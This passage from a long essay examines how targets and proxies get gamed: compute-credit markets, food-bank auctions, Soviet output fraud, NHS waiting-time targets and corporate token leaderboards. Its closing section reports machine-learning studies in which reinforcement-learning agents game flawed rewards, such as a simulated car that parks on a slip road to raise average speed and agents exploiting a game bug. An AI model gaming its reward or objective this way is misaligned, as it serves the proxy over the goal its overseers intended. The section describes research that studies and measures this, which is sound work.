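In the bottom row, A has noticed that nobody else wants chips on the first day. It bids almost nothing, gets both, and saves its credits. B is then no better off than without prices.

The proofs in *Quota Marketplace* rule this out by assuming that no team is big enough to affect prices. They also assume that teams can forecast their own needs and future prices and spend accordingly. The first assumption is reasonable for a team with a few dozen chips in a pool of hundreds of thousands, but not for a team whose training run needs a fifth of the pool. The second is a lot to ask of researchers, although the published price history helps.

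Under these assumptions, Sivan and colleagues prove that the market is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other allocation would make one team better off without making another worse off. If there were such an allocation, the team that gained would have to receive chips that cost more than it had spent, since otherwise it would already have bought them. No other team's chips could cost less than before. The total would therefore cost more at the same prices, which is impossible because both allocations contain the same chips. This argument holds however the credits were first divided, so the result would be Pareto efficient even if one team had started with 99% of them.

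### Cheating with credits

Sivan and colleagues end by describing two ways to manipulate their market, but they report no case of either. They present both as problems for a market among hostile users, since Google's rules forbid employees from deliberately disrupting others.

One way to game the system is to exploit the exchange rate between a unit's credits and the common currency. Suppose a business unit with a weight of 100 issues 1,000 credits an hour for ten hours, and its teams save them all. Each credit is worth 0.1 in the common currency, so the savings are worth 1,000. The unit then cuts its issue to 100 credits an hour. Each new credit is worth 1, and if the old ones rise with it, the savings are now worth 10,000. The company could stamp every credit with the rate at which it was issued, but then two credits in the same account could have different values. It could instead shrink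 everyone's savings when the rate changes, but engineers would lose credits because of a decision by their unit's head. Sivan and colleagues treat the choice as an open design problem.

The other trick drains rivals' budgets. Someone submits a job that needs every chip of one type at one location, and programs it to fail immediately if it starts. Suppose they bid 100 credits for 100 chips in the round where A bid 60 and B bid 40. The price doubles from 1 to 2, and A and B get 30 and 20 chips. The false job gets 50, too few to start. The system charges teams only for chips their jobs occupy, so the saboteur pays nothing.

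Charging for every assigned chip would stop this, but it would also charge honest teams when the scheduler couldn't place their jobs. A more precise method charges each job for the value of the work it displaces. The false job would then be expensive and a small job nearly free. But two jobs running side by side could have different prices, and few users would understand why. Each fix makes the system harder to understand or less fair to somebody, as do Manheim's remedies for gamed targets.

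### Potatoes and cereal

Until 2005, Feeding America, a charity that supplies more than 200 American food banks, offered each truckload of donated food to the food bank at the front of a queue. A food bank's place depended on how much food it had received relative to its Goal Factor, roughly the number of poor people in its area. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, found that a food bank with a 1% higher Goal Factor received 1.01% more food, so the queue hit its target almost exactly.

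However, the target treated every pound of food alike. Idaho's food bank was offered potatoes when it already had a warehouse full of them. A food bank that refused a load lost its place in line as if it had accepted. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of what food banks received and knew little about the rest, so it couldn't tell who needed what.

Prendergast, an economist, served on the committee that designed the replacement. Food banks now bid for truckloads twice a day in an artificial currency called shares. Feeding America sets their budgets in proportion to Goal Factor, and each midnight it redistributes the shares spent that day in the same proportions. If food banks spend 10,000 shares, one with 2% of the total Goal Factor gets 200 back. Small food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly. The price of an unwanted load can fall below zero, so a food bank earns shares for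 taking it.

The prices gave Feeding America information it had never had. A food bank could buy 49 pounds of fresh produce for the price of one pound of cereal, because most food banks already had plenty of produce from local donors. Food banks that mainly bought the cheaper kinds of food got 66% more of them than under the queue, and 10% more of the expensive kinds, partly because other food banks left shares unspent. A food bank director on the committee, who called himself a socialist and had opposed the idea, became one of the system's keenest users.

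In a later paper, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), Prendergast estimates that the change increased the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, and saved another $16 million in transport. Donations also rose by over 100 million pounds of food, although a comparison over time can't show how much of that was due to the auctions. In *Choice by Design*, Altmann uses the bids in 26,617 auctions between 2014 and 2017 to model each food bank's needs, then simulates the old queue for comparison. He estimates that the auctions brought a gain equivalent to 32.7% more food and left 87.9% of food banks better off.

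Altmann also separated the sources of the gain. About 36% came from letting food banks show how strongly they wanted a load, and 48% came from offering many loads at once instead of one after another, so that food banks could compare them. Charities that don't want a market might therefore get some of the benefit just by showing people everything available. These figures depend on how well the model reproduces the old system, since all the bids come from the new one.

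Conditions also suited a market. Prendergast notes that over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that loses a bid can usually find something similar soon. That isn't always true of scarce goods. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) followed a Missouri food bank trying to get baby formula after a government shutdown disrupted the usual supply. It won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares, but a food bank in New York won the formula for 40,000, more than the Missouri food bank's whole balance. The New York food bank may have bid more because it had more hungry babies to feed, or just because it had more shares.

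### Who decides what a team can spend

When everyone wants more than they can afford, a market may do little more than divide resources in proportion to the budgets managers set. In the round where A and B both wanted 100 chips, they had 60% and 40% of the credits and got the same shares of the chips. A manager could have assigned those amounts without an auction. The market did better than a fixed split only when B wanted less than its share, because A could use the surplus and B could save its credits for another day.

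The same holds over longer periods. Sivan and colleagues prove that a team's share of the chips is at least its share of the credits, divided by the ratio of the average price it pays to the average price overall. A team with 10% of the credits that pays 25% more than average, because it tends to need chips at busy times, still gets at least 8% of the chips. They call this guarantee fairness, and report that average prices don't differ much between teams. The administrators who hand out credits therefore largely determine how many chips each team gets, while prices mostly determine when it gets them and which kind.

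So administrators now judge value when they allocate credits, not chips. This is better in some ways, because they compare teams on a single scale instead of arguing about every chip type and location, and they don't need to know what each job does. But they must still decide whether a team studying a new kind of model deserves as much as a team improving Gemini. Sivan and colleagues say that credits should reflect each team's impact, and that the single scale makes it easier to compare what teams achieve with their credits. Someone has to measure that impact, which brings back the problem of gaming.

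Feeding America has an easier task. A food bank can't easily raise its Goal Factor, an imperfect proxy for need, because it can't change how many poor people live nearby. A company could use a similar measure, such as the number of researchers on a team, but that would reward managers for hiring. Neither Google paper offers a measure of research value that researchers can't control.

### When someone tops up the budget

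A budget restrains a team only if the team expects to live within it. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called a budget constraint soft when somebody else, typically the state, will pay for overspending. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), he defined a budget as softer the more likely the organisation thinks a rescue is. Subsidies, tax exemptions and easy loans can all soften a budget, and they make firms respond less to prices.

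Suppose a team has a job worth 1.2 credits per chip when the price is 2. If its budget is firm, the team should wait. But if it sees a 50% chance that an administrator will replace whatever it spends, its expected cost is only 1 credit per chip, so it runs the job. The posted price is still 2, but it no longer keeps low-value work off the chips.

Sivan and colleagues present easy top-ups as an advantage, because an administrator who thinks a request is deserving can issue more credits "without concerns for which team to reclaim chips from". The administrator doesn't have to choose a team, but the chips still come from someone. Suppose a business unit has 100 chips and two teams, which each receive 50 credits and want all the chips they can get. Each team gets 50 chips at a price of 1 credit per chip. If the administrator gives the second team another 50 credits, the price rises to 1.5 and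 the first team gets only 33 chips. The first team has lost 17 chips without anyone deciding to take them, and it may not know whom to complain to.

Sometimes this is what the company wants, because the second team has found something important. But teams may learn to spend early and plead for more later, with credits going to whoever pleads best. Google has some protection against this, because a business unit buys its market weight with real money that it could have spent on staff or equipment, and issuing more credits doesn't raise the unit's total purchasing power. The constraint is therefore firmer between units than within them, unless company administrators also raise a unit's weight on request. Sivan and colleagues say that teams now negotiate for extra capacity relatively rarely, but they don't say how many top-ups there are.

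Feeding America has kept its budgets firmer. A small food bank can borrow shares for an expensive load, but at least half of its later income goes towards the debt until it is repaid. The charity also set up a committee to hear appeals for extra shares, but no food bank had ever appealed when Prendergast wrote in 2017.

Firm budgets can cause trouble if users build up large savings. In *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, AuYoung, Chun and colleagues (2007) ran auctions on two shared research systems, found that uneven use led to large differences in budgets, and recommended a tax on savings. Feeding America stops giving shares to a food bank that has accumulated 200,000. AuYoung and colleagues also found that some users couldn't or wouldn't accept the uncertainty of an auction, so they let people buy immediately at a higher price.

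A company could combine these rules by letting a team borrow against its future credits and limiting how much it can save. A team with an urgent experiment could then get chips at once, but it would give up some of its own later work instead of another team's. If the experiment went well, managers could raise the team's credit income at the next review, where they would have to say which teams should get less.

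## Can checking keep people from gaming a target?

A manager who raises a team's credits because its experiment went well is usually relying on the team's own report of the result. Supporters of well-designed targets answer that someone else can check the report. Soviet planners, the English health service and two American technology companies all judged people by numbers those people could influence, but some checked the numbers much more carefully than others.

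### Soviet output at the prices of 1926

The most famous evidence against Soviet targets is a joke about a nail factory. Planners judge the factory by the number of nails it makes, so it makes tiny ones, and when they switch to weight, it makes one gigantic nail. The joke has spread so widely that it can be mistaken for history, but the archives that Russia opened in the 1990s contain better evidence, most of it about prices and paperwork.

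Planners could set targets for coal in tonnes and for electricity in kilowatt-hours, but most factories made many different products, so planners needed a common unit to add them up. Harrison (1998), in *Prices, Planners, and Producers*, explains that they used roubles. They couldn't use current prices, because a factory could then have met its target just by charging more. From 1928 to 1950 they valued output at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27", which were used only for setting targets and reporting results, not for buying and selling.

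Many products had no 1926/27 price because nobody made them then. A factory that introduced a product set the product's unchanged price itself, usually from the costs of the first three months of production, when volumes were small and costs were high. Suppose an old lathe counts for 1,000 roubles and a new model costs 3,000 to make at first. A year later, the new lathe takes only a fifth more work than the old one but still counts for 3,000. If the factory switches from making 100 old lathes to making 50 new ones, its reported output rises from 100,000 roubles to 150,000, even though it does 40% less work.

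According to a Soviet document of 1934, unchanged prices for metal products in general were about one and a half times American prices of 1926/27. For new products, they were often four or five times the price of the same goods from abroad. Some of this gap must reflect the real cost of starting industries from nothing, so it doesn't measure how much managers exaggerated.

Planners tried to tighten the rules in 1935. A factory now had to correct a new product's price for inflation, using a similar product that it already made:

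unchanged price = introduction price × (similar product's unchanged price / its current price).

The factory chose which similar product to compare its new product with. A new lathe with an introduction price of 3,000 roubles would get an unchanged price of 1,500 if compared with a lathe that cost 1,000 in 1926 and costs 2,000 now. It would get 2,850 if compared with a lathe introduced in 1934 that has an unchanged price of 1,900 and a current price of 2,000. The commission meant to review these choices had too few staff. In 1934 alone, planners and statisticians had approved more than 39,000 prices.

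The statisticians also decided that no revision should normally change a ministry's total output by more than 1%, because a larger change would have contradicted growth figures that the government had already published. They could therefore leave a new product's price alone even when they saw that it was absurdly high. This fits well with Goodhart's point about authorities who want to show that they have met their target.

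The system did hold down the prices of old products. Harrison compared prices in three samples of about 30 products each before and after revisions and found no significant rise in any sample. To get a more generous price, a manager had to introduce a product that was new or could pass for new, which took some effort. By 1947, though, current prices were 25 times the unchanged prices in some branches of the light and food industries and about equal to them in shipbuilding, so a rouble of output in the plan was no longer comparable between industries.

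### False reports

Managers could also report goods that didn't exist, additions known in Russian as *pripiski*. The temptation was strong, because a factory director who missed a monthly target by one percentage point could lose a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary. In *Forging Success*, Harrison (2010) studied the practice in two sets of records, one from a wave of trials after a secret decree of July 1946 and the other from the Communist Party's own investigators.

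| | Trials, 1946–47 | Party investigations, 1943–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 160, with summaries of 59 | 101, of which 88 proven |
| People accused | 163 in the 59 summaries | 454 |
| Average number accused per case | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Average public loss, where known | 124,000 roubles | 1.7 million roubles |
| Usual result | Prison | Reassignment or something milder |

For comparison, the average public employee earned about 570 roubles a month in 1946 and 1,000 in 1961.

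Some managers counted the next month's output toward the current month's target. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its August target, but it did not meet that target until 15 September. By the end of September it still had 44% of that month's tanks to make. The regional party secretary knew this and told the director to catch up quietly. The factory reported success to Moscow again, and the minister congratulated it on winning third prize in a national competition. Its workers, who knew the reports were false, began to grumble, and this probably exposed the deception.

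Others misrepresented the goods they delivered. In the last days of 1960, officials in the same city accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water or heating, and in some cases roofs. In the most elaborate frauds, the buyer was a partner. In November 1960, farms in one Ukrainian district sold the state 2,000 tonnes of potatoes on paper, for 680,000 roubles, and promised to deliver them in spring. By then the potatoes were gone, so the farms bought them back at the retail price, for 1.4 million roubles. Both the farms and the state buyers had met their targets, but the farms had lost 720,000 roubles and consumers received none of the potatoes.

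A buyer is normally the best check on a supplier, since a factory's managers notice at once when no steel arrives. In these cases the buyer also had a target, and the buyer and supplier often shared a superior who needed both their reports to look good. One investigation found 76 officials who knew about the same fraud.

### What happened to people who were caught

The Soviet courts were harsh while the campaign lasted. They convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted between October 1946 and January 1947, and sentenced four to death. But the campaign was tiny for a country with tens of thousands of farms and factories, and it soon ran out of cases. In 1948, by contrast, the courts jailed more than 300,000 people for six years or longer under a law against theft of state property.

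In normal times the party dealt with false accounting itself. About four in five proven cases ended with reassignment, a reprimand or less, and the investigators considered prosecution in only about one in seven. Harrison found no relationship between the punishment and the size of the fraud, the number of people involved or the method. People who reported fraud often fared worse than those who committed it, because their complaints usually concerned their own bosses.

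Severe penalties don't deter much if liars are rarely caught. Suppose a manager will lose a bonus of 300 roubles if he admits that he missed his target. If he lies, he has a 2% chance of being caught and losing 1,000 roubles, an expected loss of 20. Making the penalty ten times as large raises the expected loss to 200, which is still less than the bonus. Keeping the original penalty but catching 40% of liars raises it to 400, so he does better by admitting that he missed the target.

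The records don't show how common fraud was. Investigators may have picked the most serious or embarrassing complaints, and 101 investigations in two decades can't represent every factory in the country. Harrison argues that minor frauds must have outnumbered the reported ones at least a hundredfold, partly by analogy with surveys in which far more scientists admit to minor misconduct than to inventing data. He may be right, since former officials also described small falsehoods as routine, but the estimate depends on Soviet managers resembling scientists in this respect.

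The largest known scandal began when Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, promised to match American meat consumption. The party chief of Riazan province, Aleksei Larionov, pledged an enormous increase in deliveries, and other provinces followed. Officials slaughtered breeding stock, bought meat from neighbouring provinces and sold it to the state again, and counted future deliveries as already made. The scheme became harder to sustain as more provinces joined, because there was less meat left to buy. It collapsed in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself. Harrison points out that an honest attempt to meet the pledge would have required killing even more animals and would eventually have left consumers with less meat than the fraud did.

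### A plan that kept changing

To punish someone for missing a target, the checker has to know what the target was. In Soviet industry this was often unclear. Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, traced plans from the centre to the factories through the files of two industrial ministries, and found that many arrived after the work had begun. In 1937 the administration that ran the metals industry gave most of its factories their final annual plans in August or September. Some textile firms drew up their 1933 plans only so that they could report on them.

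Superiors also changed targets while factories were trying to meet them. On 9 June 1937, three weeks before the quarter ended, the metals administration raised one factory's target for ammonium sulphate from 6,080 to 6,290 tonnes. It raised another factory's quarterly sales target by 30% halfway through the quarter. At a meeting in December 1946, the minister of the aviation industry complained that having one plan would be better than changing it twenty times.

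If a ministry raises a factory's target from 100 to 110 in the final weeks, an output of 104 becomes a failure. The director may think that falsely reporting 110 does less harm than truthfully reporting 104, and his superiors may agree, since they would otherwise have to admit that they had set an impossible target. Gregory and Harrison's survey, *Allocation under Dictatorship* (2005), found that people at the top throughout Stalin's administration likewise made formal rules and then broke them. A fixed plan would have made lying easier to identify, but it would also have left planners unable to react to a war or a bad harvest, and the ratchet effect already gave factories a reason to hide what they could do.

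None of this shows that Soviet targets failed to raise output. The country built a great deal of heavy industry while it used them, although we cannot observe how much it would have built without them. Harrison thinks false reports could distort the figures for particular years but are unlikely to have affected the long-run growth rate much.

### Waiting times in England and Scotland

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood saw a resemblance between Soviet planning and the English health service of the early 2000s. Their article *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) examines the star ratings that the government introduced in 2001. Each year the government gave every hospital trust, a public body that runs one or more hospitals, between zero and three stars, and it later rated ambulance trusts too. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets. People called the system "targets and terror"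 because the government published the ratings and the chief executive of a failing trust could lose their job.

The main targets set time limits. The longest permitted wait for a planned operation fell in steps from 18 months in 2001 to six months at the end of 2005. Emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours. Ambulances had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes.

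Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department, and by the spring of 2004 only about 5% did. The ambulance target dated from 1996 but carried few consequences at first, and in 1999 some services reached only about 40% of urgent calls in time. After the target began to count towards the star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

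Some of this improvement was false. If nobody alters the records, they should show about as many ambulances arriving just before eight minutes as just after. Suppose a service would normally record 50 arrivals in the last half-minute before the limit and 48 in the next, but records 85 and 13. Staff have probably recorded about 35 late arrivals as on time. The health service's inspectors found signs that about a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times in this way. Trusts also differed about fivefold in the share of emergency calls they classed as most urgent, which may reflect different judgments as well as gaming.

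In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that nine hospital trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. When the Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, it found reporting errors in at least one measure at 19 of them, though errors aren't always deliberate. According to official figures for 2004–05, about 96% of patients left emergency departments within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey remembered leaving that soon. Misjudged time may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

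The most serious harm that Bevan and Hood describe occurred at an eye hospital that met its waiting-time target for new patients by postponing follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Staff there estimated that at least 25 people lost their sight over two years as a result. An auditor who checked only the waiting times of new patients would have found them correct.

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could say how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because there was no systematic audit. In *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the English regime. They looked at how the share of patients waiting more than six, nine and twelve months changed in each country. If one of those shares fell by 12 percentage points in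 England and by 4 in Scotland, the method would attribute the 8-point difference to the targets. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally, such as a new surgical technique.

Propper and colleagues found that long waits fell more in England, whether they used published or unpublished waiting-list data, though the size of the effect differed. A second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), also compared English hospitals with one another. Hospitals with many long waits in 2001 were under more pressure than those with few, and they responded more. The researchers found no sign that hospitals had taken work away from less closely monitored care, or that patients left hospital in worse health.

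Altered waiting lists could explain part of the fall, but the known cases are too few to explain most of it. The English list had about a million people in 2001, so 6,000 altered records would be 0.6% of it. Undetected cases would add to this, but there would have to be very many to cancel the difference from Scotland. The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because hospitals treated many patients sooner while some also cheated, and a disaster in one eye clinic may not show up in national averages.

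### Four hours in the emergency department

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), a later study of the four-hour target by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, estimated that the target shortened affected patients' stays by about 20 minutes. The study looked at the large number of patients who left emergency departments just before the limit, and estimated how long they would have stayed without the target by fitting a smooth curve to the rest of the data. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people to hospital wards, some of them presumably to meet the limit.

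Deaths among the affected patients fell by about 14%, even though the theory of measured and unmeasured tasks suggests that these distortions should have worried a health minister. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to faster treatment, because the benefit was greatest where it should be if waiting itself is dangerous. The estimate assumes that nothing except the target changes sharply near four hours, which seems reasonable for an administrative limit with no medical meaning.

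A study in the *Emergency Medicine Journal* by Jones and colleagues (2022) supports the idea that long waits are dangerous. It covered more than five million emergency admissions in England between 2016 and 2018, and found about one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for a bed. This doesn't prove that the waits caused the deaths, because sicker patients may wait longer for reasons missing from the data.

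English hospitals last met the national standard of 95% within four hours in 2015, and the government has since set lower interim goals, such as 76% for March 2024. To reach 95%, a hospital has to move nearly everyone in time, including old and very ill patients who need a bed, but a lower goal lets it get most of the way by speeding up care for patients with minor injuries such as sprained ankles. Once a patient has waited more than four hours, the hospital's score is the same whether the wait ends after five hours or fifteen, although the research suggests that the danger grows during this time.

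### Ranking staff by their use of AI

AI models process text in small pieces called tokens, and companies pay for AI largely by the token. In 2026 some executives at several technology companies treated heavy token use as a sign of a good employee, a measure far removed from its purpose. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, saying he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens a year.

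An employee at Meta built a ranking of staff by AI token use, called Claudeonomics after Anthropic's model Claude. It covered the company's staff of about 85,000, listed the top 250 users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Total use over 30 days exceeded 60 trillion tokens. Munis estimates that the top user alone could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at the list price of $5 per million tokens, though a customer as large as Meta may pay less.

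The ranking closed two days after the press reported it in April. According to a message on the page, it closed because its data had been shared outside the company; there was no mention of waste. Meta said the employee had taken it down without being asked. The company kept a separate, official dashboard of engineers' token use. Some employees reportedly left AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, running for hours to raise their totals, but nobody has published a figure for how much of the 60 trillion this explains. Meta had told staff that "AI-driven impact", which refers to results, would be a core expectation for 2026. There is no public evidence that a place in the ranking affected anyone's pay.

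Amazon also had a formal target. It wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and had begun to track token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which cites the Financial Times. Amazon describes the best-known leaderboard, KiroRank, as an informal employee project. Roytburg (2026), in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*, reports that the company told staff their token totals wouldn't count in performance reviews.

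The claims of gaming come from employees, most of whom were describing other people. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reports that some said colleagues were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents, to automate unnecessary work. One employee told the Financial Times that managers looked at the numbers regardless of the official policy. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, took the problem seriously enough to tell staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." The employees' accounts are believable, but they don't show how many people gamed the target.

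Amazon shut KiroRank down in May. According to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*, individual teams could keep measuring their use, and the company still tracks tokens to control costs. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive* reports that Amazon published new guidelines for engineers on 27 October. The guidelines call token counts, adoption rates and the volume of code changes "deeply flawed" as targets but allow managers to use them as indicators, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026). Goodhart took much the same position on the money supply. Under the guidelines, engineers should also say when AI doesn't help with a task, and this counts as a useful result.

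The promise about performance reviews evidently didn't remove the incentive. A ranking offers status even without a bonus, and employees can't know what a manager will remember in December. Those who doubt the promise have good reason to keep their totals up, particularly when they don't pay for the tokens.

Other companies responded to the bills by capping employees' use of AI. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta, Uber and AT&T were doing this by June. A cap saves money, but it also counts tokens instead of results, and an engineer close to the limit may skip a worthwhile run. Amazon has tried to measure results more closely with "normalized deployments", which is based on shipped code, according to the Miami Herald. Unless the normalising corrects for it, an engineer could inflate this measure by shipping one change in four pieces, much as the support engineer split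 her tickets.

### Who checked, and with what

| | Who checked | What they could compare | What followed from being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet factories | Ministries and party investigators, often after a complaint | Suppliers' reports with buyers' receipts, unless the two colluded | Prison during campaigns, otherwise usually a reprimand or another post |
| English health care | Auditors making spot checks, and later researchers | Reported times with call records, patient surveys and Scottish data | Inquiries at the trusts concerned, but no regular audit to find others |
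| Token rankings | Managers, colleagues and reporters | Token totals with what people said about the work | Closure of the ranking, with no reported punishment |

The people best placed to check often benefited from the false number. A Soviet regional secretary needed his factories to succeed, and a British health minister had promised voters shorter waits. Technology companies have mixed motives. Roytburg notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all invested heavily in the technology they were urging staff to use, but they also paid for every wasted token. That expense may be why Amazon acted within weeks of the first reports, while Soviet officials, who lost nothing from false reports of potatoes, tolerated such schemes for years.

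A checker who is independent of the person being judged can still be fooled if they see only one number. A party investigator from Moscow could compare a factory's report with the buyer's receipt and find that they matched, because the same people had arranged both. Gaming by the English ambulance services was easier to detect because every call had a time recorded to the minute, and no single manager controlled the overall pattern across thousands of calls. Amazon and Meta have logs of what each agent did, which would be a much better source than a total. Someone would still have to judge whether the task was worth doing, which takes longer than counting.

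Being caught lying also has to be worse for a person than admitting failure. An English chief executive could lose the job for missing a target, and a Soviet director could lose a bonus worth as much as half his basic salary. In both systems, a person who expected to miss had a strong reason to risk a lie that inspectors would probably never find. Checking would work better if organisations punished a miss lightly and a false report heavily, but politicians who want quick results tend to punish misses heavily.

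### When the target was worth having

The English waiting-time targets probably did more good than harm. Patients want shorter waits for their own sake, so the measure was close to the goal. Hospitals could shorten waits honestly, such as by operating at weekends, and the government was spending more on hospitals at the same time. Outsiders could also compare the results with another country's. The case for the four-hour target is stronger if the estimate of lives saved is right, because a 14% fall in deaths outweighs a good deal of unnecessary testing. The balance is less certain for ambulances, since no study of similar quality has separated the effect of faster driving from that of altered records.

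An audit of the reported number can't settle whether a target was worthwhile, even when it reveals cheating. Suppose a hospital reports 1,000 fewer long waits, and an audit shows that 200 of those reductions exist only on paper. The other 800 patients really were treated sooner. Whether the target did more good than harm depends on what the hospital neglected in order to treat them. A few patients who went blind as a result could outweigh hundreds who waited some months less for a minor operation.

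Token rankings have the weakest case of the three. Tokens are a cost, so a company that rewards people for using more of them pays twice if the work is useless. The one respectable argument for such a target, which the analyst Gil Luria made to Roytburg, is that most people won't change how they work without some incentive. A modest goal for trying the tools, which an employee can meet in an afternoon, would provide that incentive without rewarding anyone for leaving an agent on all night. Meta's chief technology officer says his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is five to ten times as productive, but a very good engineer may simply find more uses for tokens.

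Companies and hospitals could get better evidence from randomised trials. A company could show a token ranking to a random half of its teams, then ask reviewers who don't know which teams saw it to judge a sample of finished work. If the teams with the ranking used twice as many tokens for work of the same value, half of their tokens were wasted. A health service could introduce a new target in some regions before others, in random order, and measure deaths and untargeted care such as follow-up appointments along with waiting times. It would also need unannounced audits of a random sample of records, at the same rate in regions with and without the target, because inspecting one group more often would make it look more dishonest.

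It is too late to run an experiment in the Soviet Union, but historians could still compare suppliers' reports with buyers' records for factories that nobody had accused of fraud. A random sample would give the first real estimate of how common false reports were, though it would miss cases where the buyer and supplier had agreed to falsify their records in the same way.

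## Does stronger optimisation make a wrong objective worse, and do limits help?

Machine-learning researchers can rerun a simulation with different targets as often as they like, which historians can't do with Soviet industry. The researchers can write down both a true goal and a flawed proxy for it, train a program on the proxy alone, and score the result on both. They can also make the program more capable step by step and watch for the point where the two scores diverge. Theorems about omitted attributes and capable agents depend on their assumptions, so these experiments are a useful second test of the case for restraint.

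### The car that never merges

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed objectives for programs in four simulators: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the objective a reward, the program an agent, and the behaviour it learns a policy.

In one traffic simulation, cars on a slip road merge onto a busy highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the agent controls how a few others accelerate. The true reward is higher for a short average journey time and gentle acceleration. The proxy reward replaces journey time with average speed, which seems equivalent.

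Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly, while agents with larger networks learned to stop on the slip road and stay there. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway, the agent's car is on the slip road, and all have 1,000 metres to go. If the agent merges, all 21 cars average 22 metres per second and take about 45 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second, and the average speed across all 21 cars rises to 23.8. But if the stopped car waits an hour, the average journey time rises to about three and a half minutes.

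Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a particular size, which they call a phase transition. Increasing other kinds of capability could also lower the true reward. When a traffic agent could control acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training on a reward that undervalued smooth flying first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

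Whether some of these results count as failures depends on what one takes the true goal to be. The pandemic agent could tighten, relax or keep social-distancing rules each day, and its proxy reward left out the political damage the rules could do. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average severity of the rules low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules before hospitals fill up may cause unrest, but a health minister might call it a success.

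In the insulin simulator, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. At the study's prices, avoiding one emergency visit would pay for about 4,200 units of insulin, but the larger network's extra insulin still cost more than it saved. Later researchers used the same simulator with the goals roughly swapped, so that health was the true reward. These experiments can show how far a program departs from a goal that the researchers chose.

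More capable agents did better in another version of Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible and the true reward was the game score. They flew more skilfully, survived longer and collected more points for passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.

Checking the proxy against past results would have given little warning. In most cases the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated across 30 trial runs, even for policies that had begun to do badly. The researchers also tried three automatic alarms, which compared a new policy's choices with those of a smaller policy that people had checked. One alarm gave a bad pandemic policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one 88% of the time, but each alarm did about as well as guessing on at least one of the five tasks.

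Sudden drops are a problem for an owner who plans to increase optimisation gradually and monitor the results. The proxy may keep improving during the drop, so the owner has to monitor something closer to the goal, such as journey times, and keep last week's version ready to restore.

### A true score that rises and then falls

AI companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far this training can go before the answers get worse. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model's scores instead and treated those as the truth. Smaller reward models, trained on the large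 model's labels for about 100,000 pairs of answers, served as proxies.

The researchers optimised against these proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is the square root of that divergence, the true score is

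R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The original model's average score is zero. α measures the gain per unit of distance while the proxy still works, and β measures how quickly the proxy's faults reduce that gain. With best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly, returning to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

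For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the formula shows what happens as the program chooses from more answers. This table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

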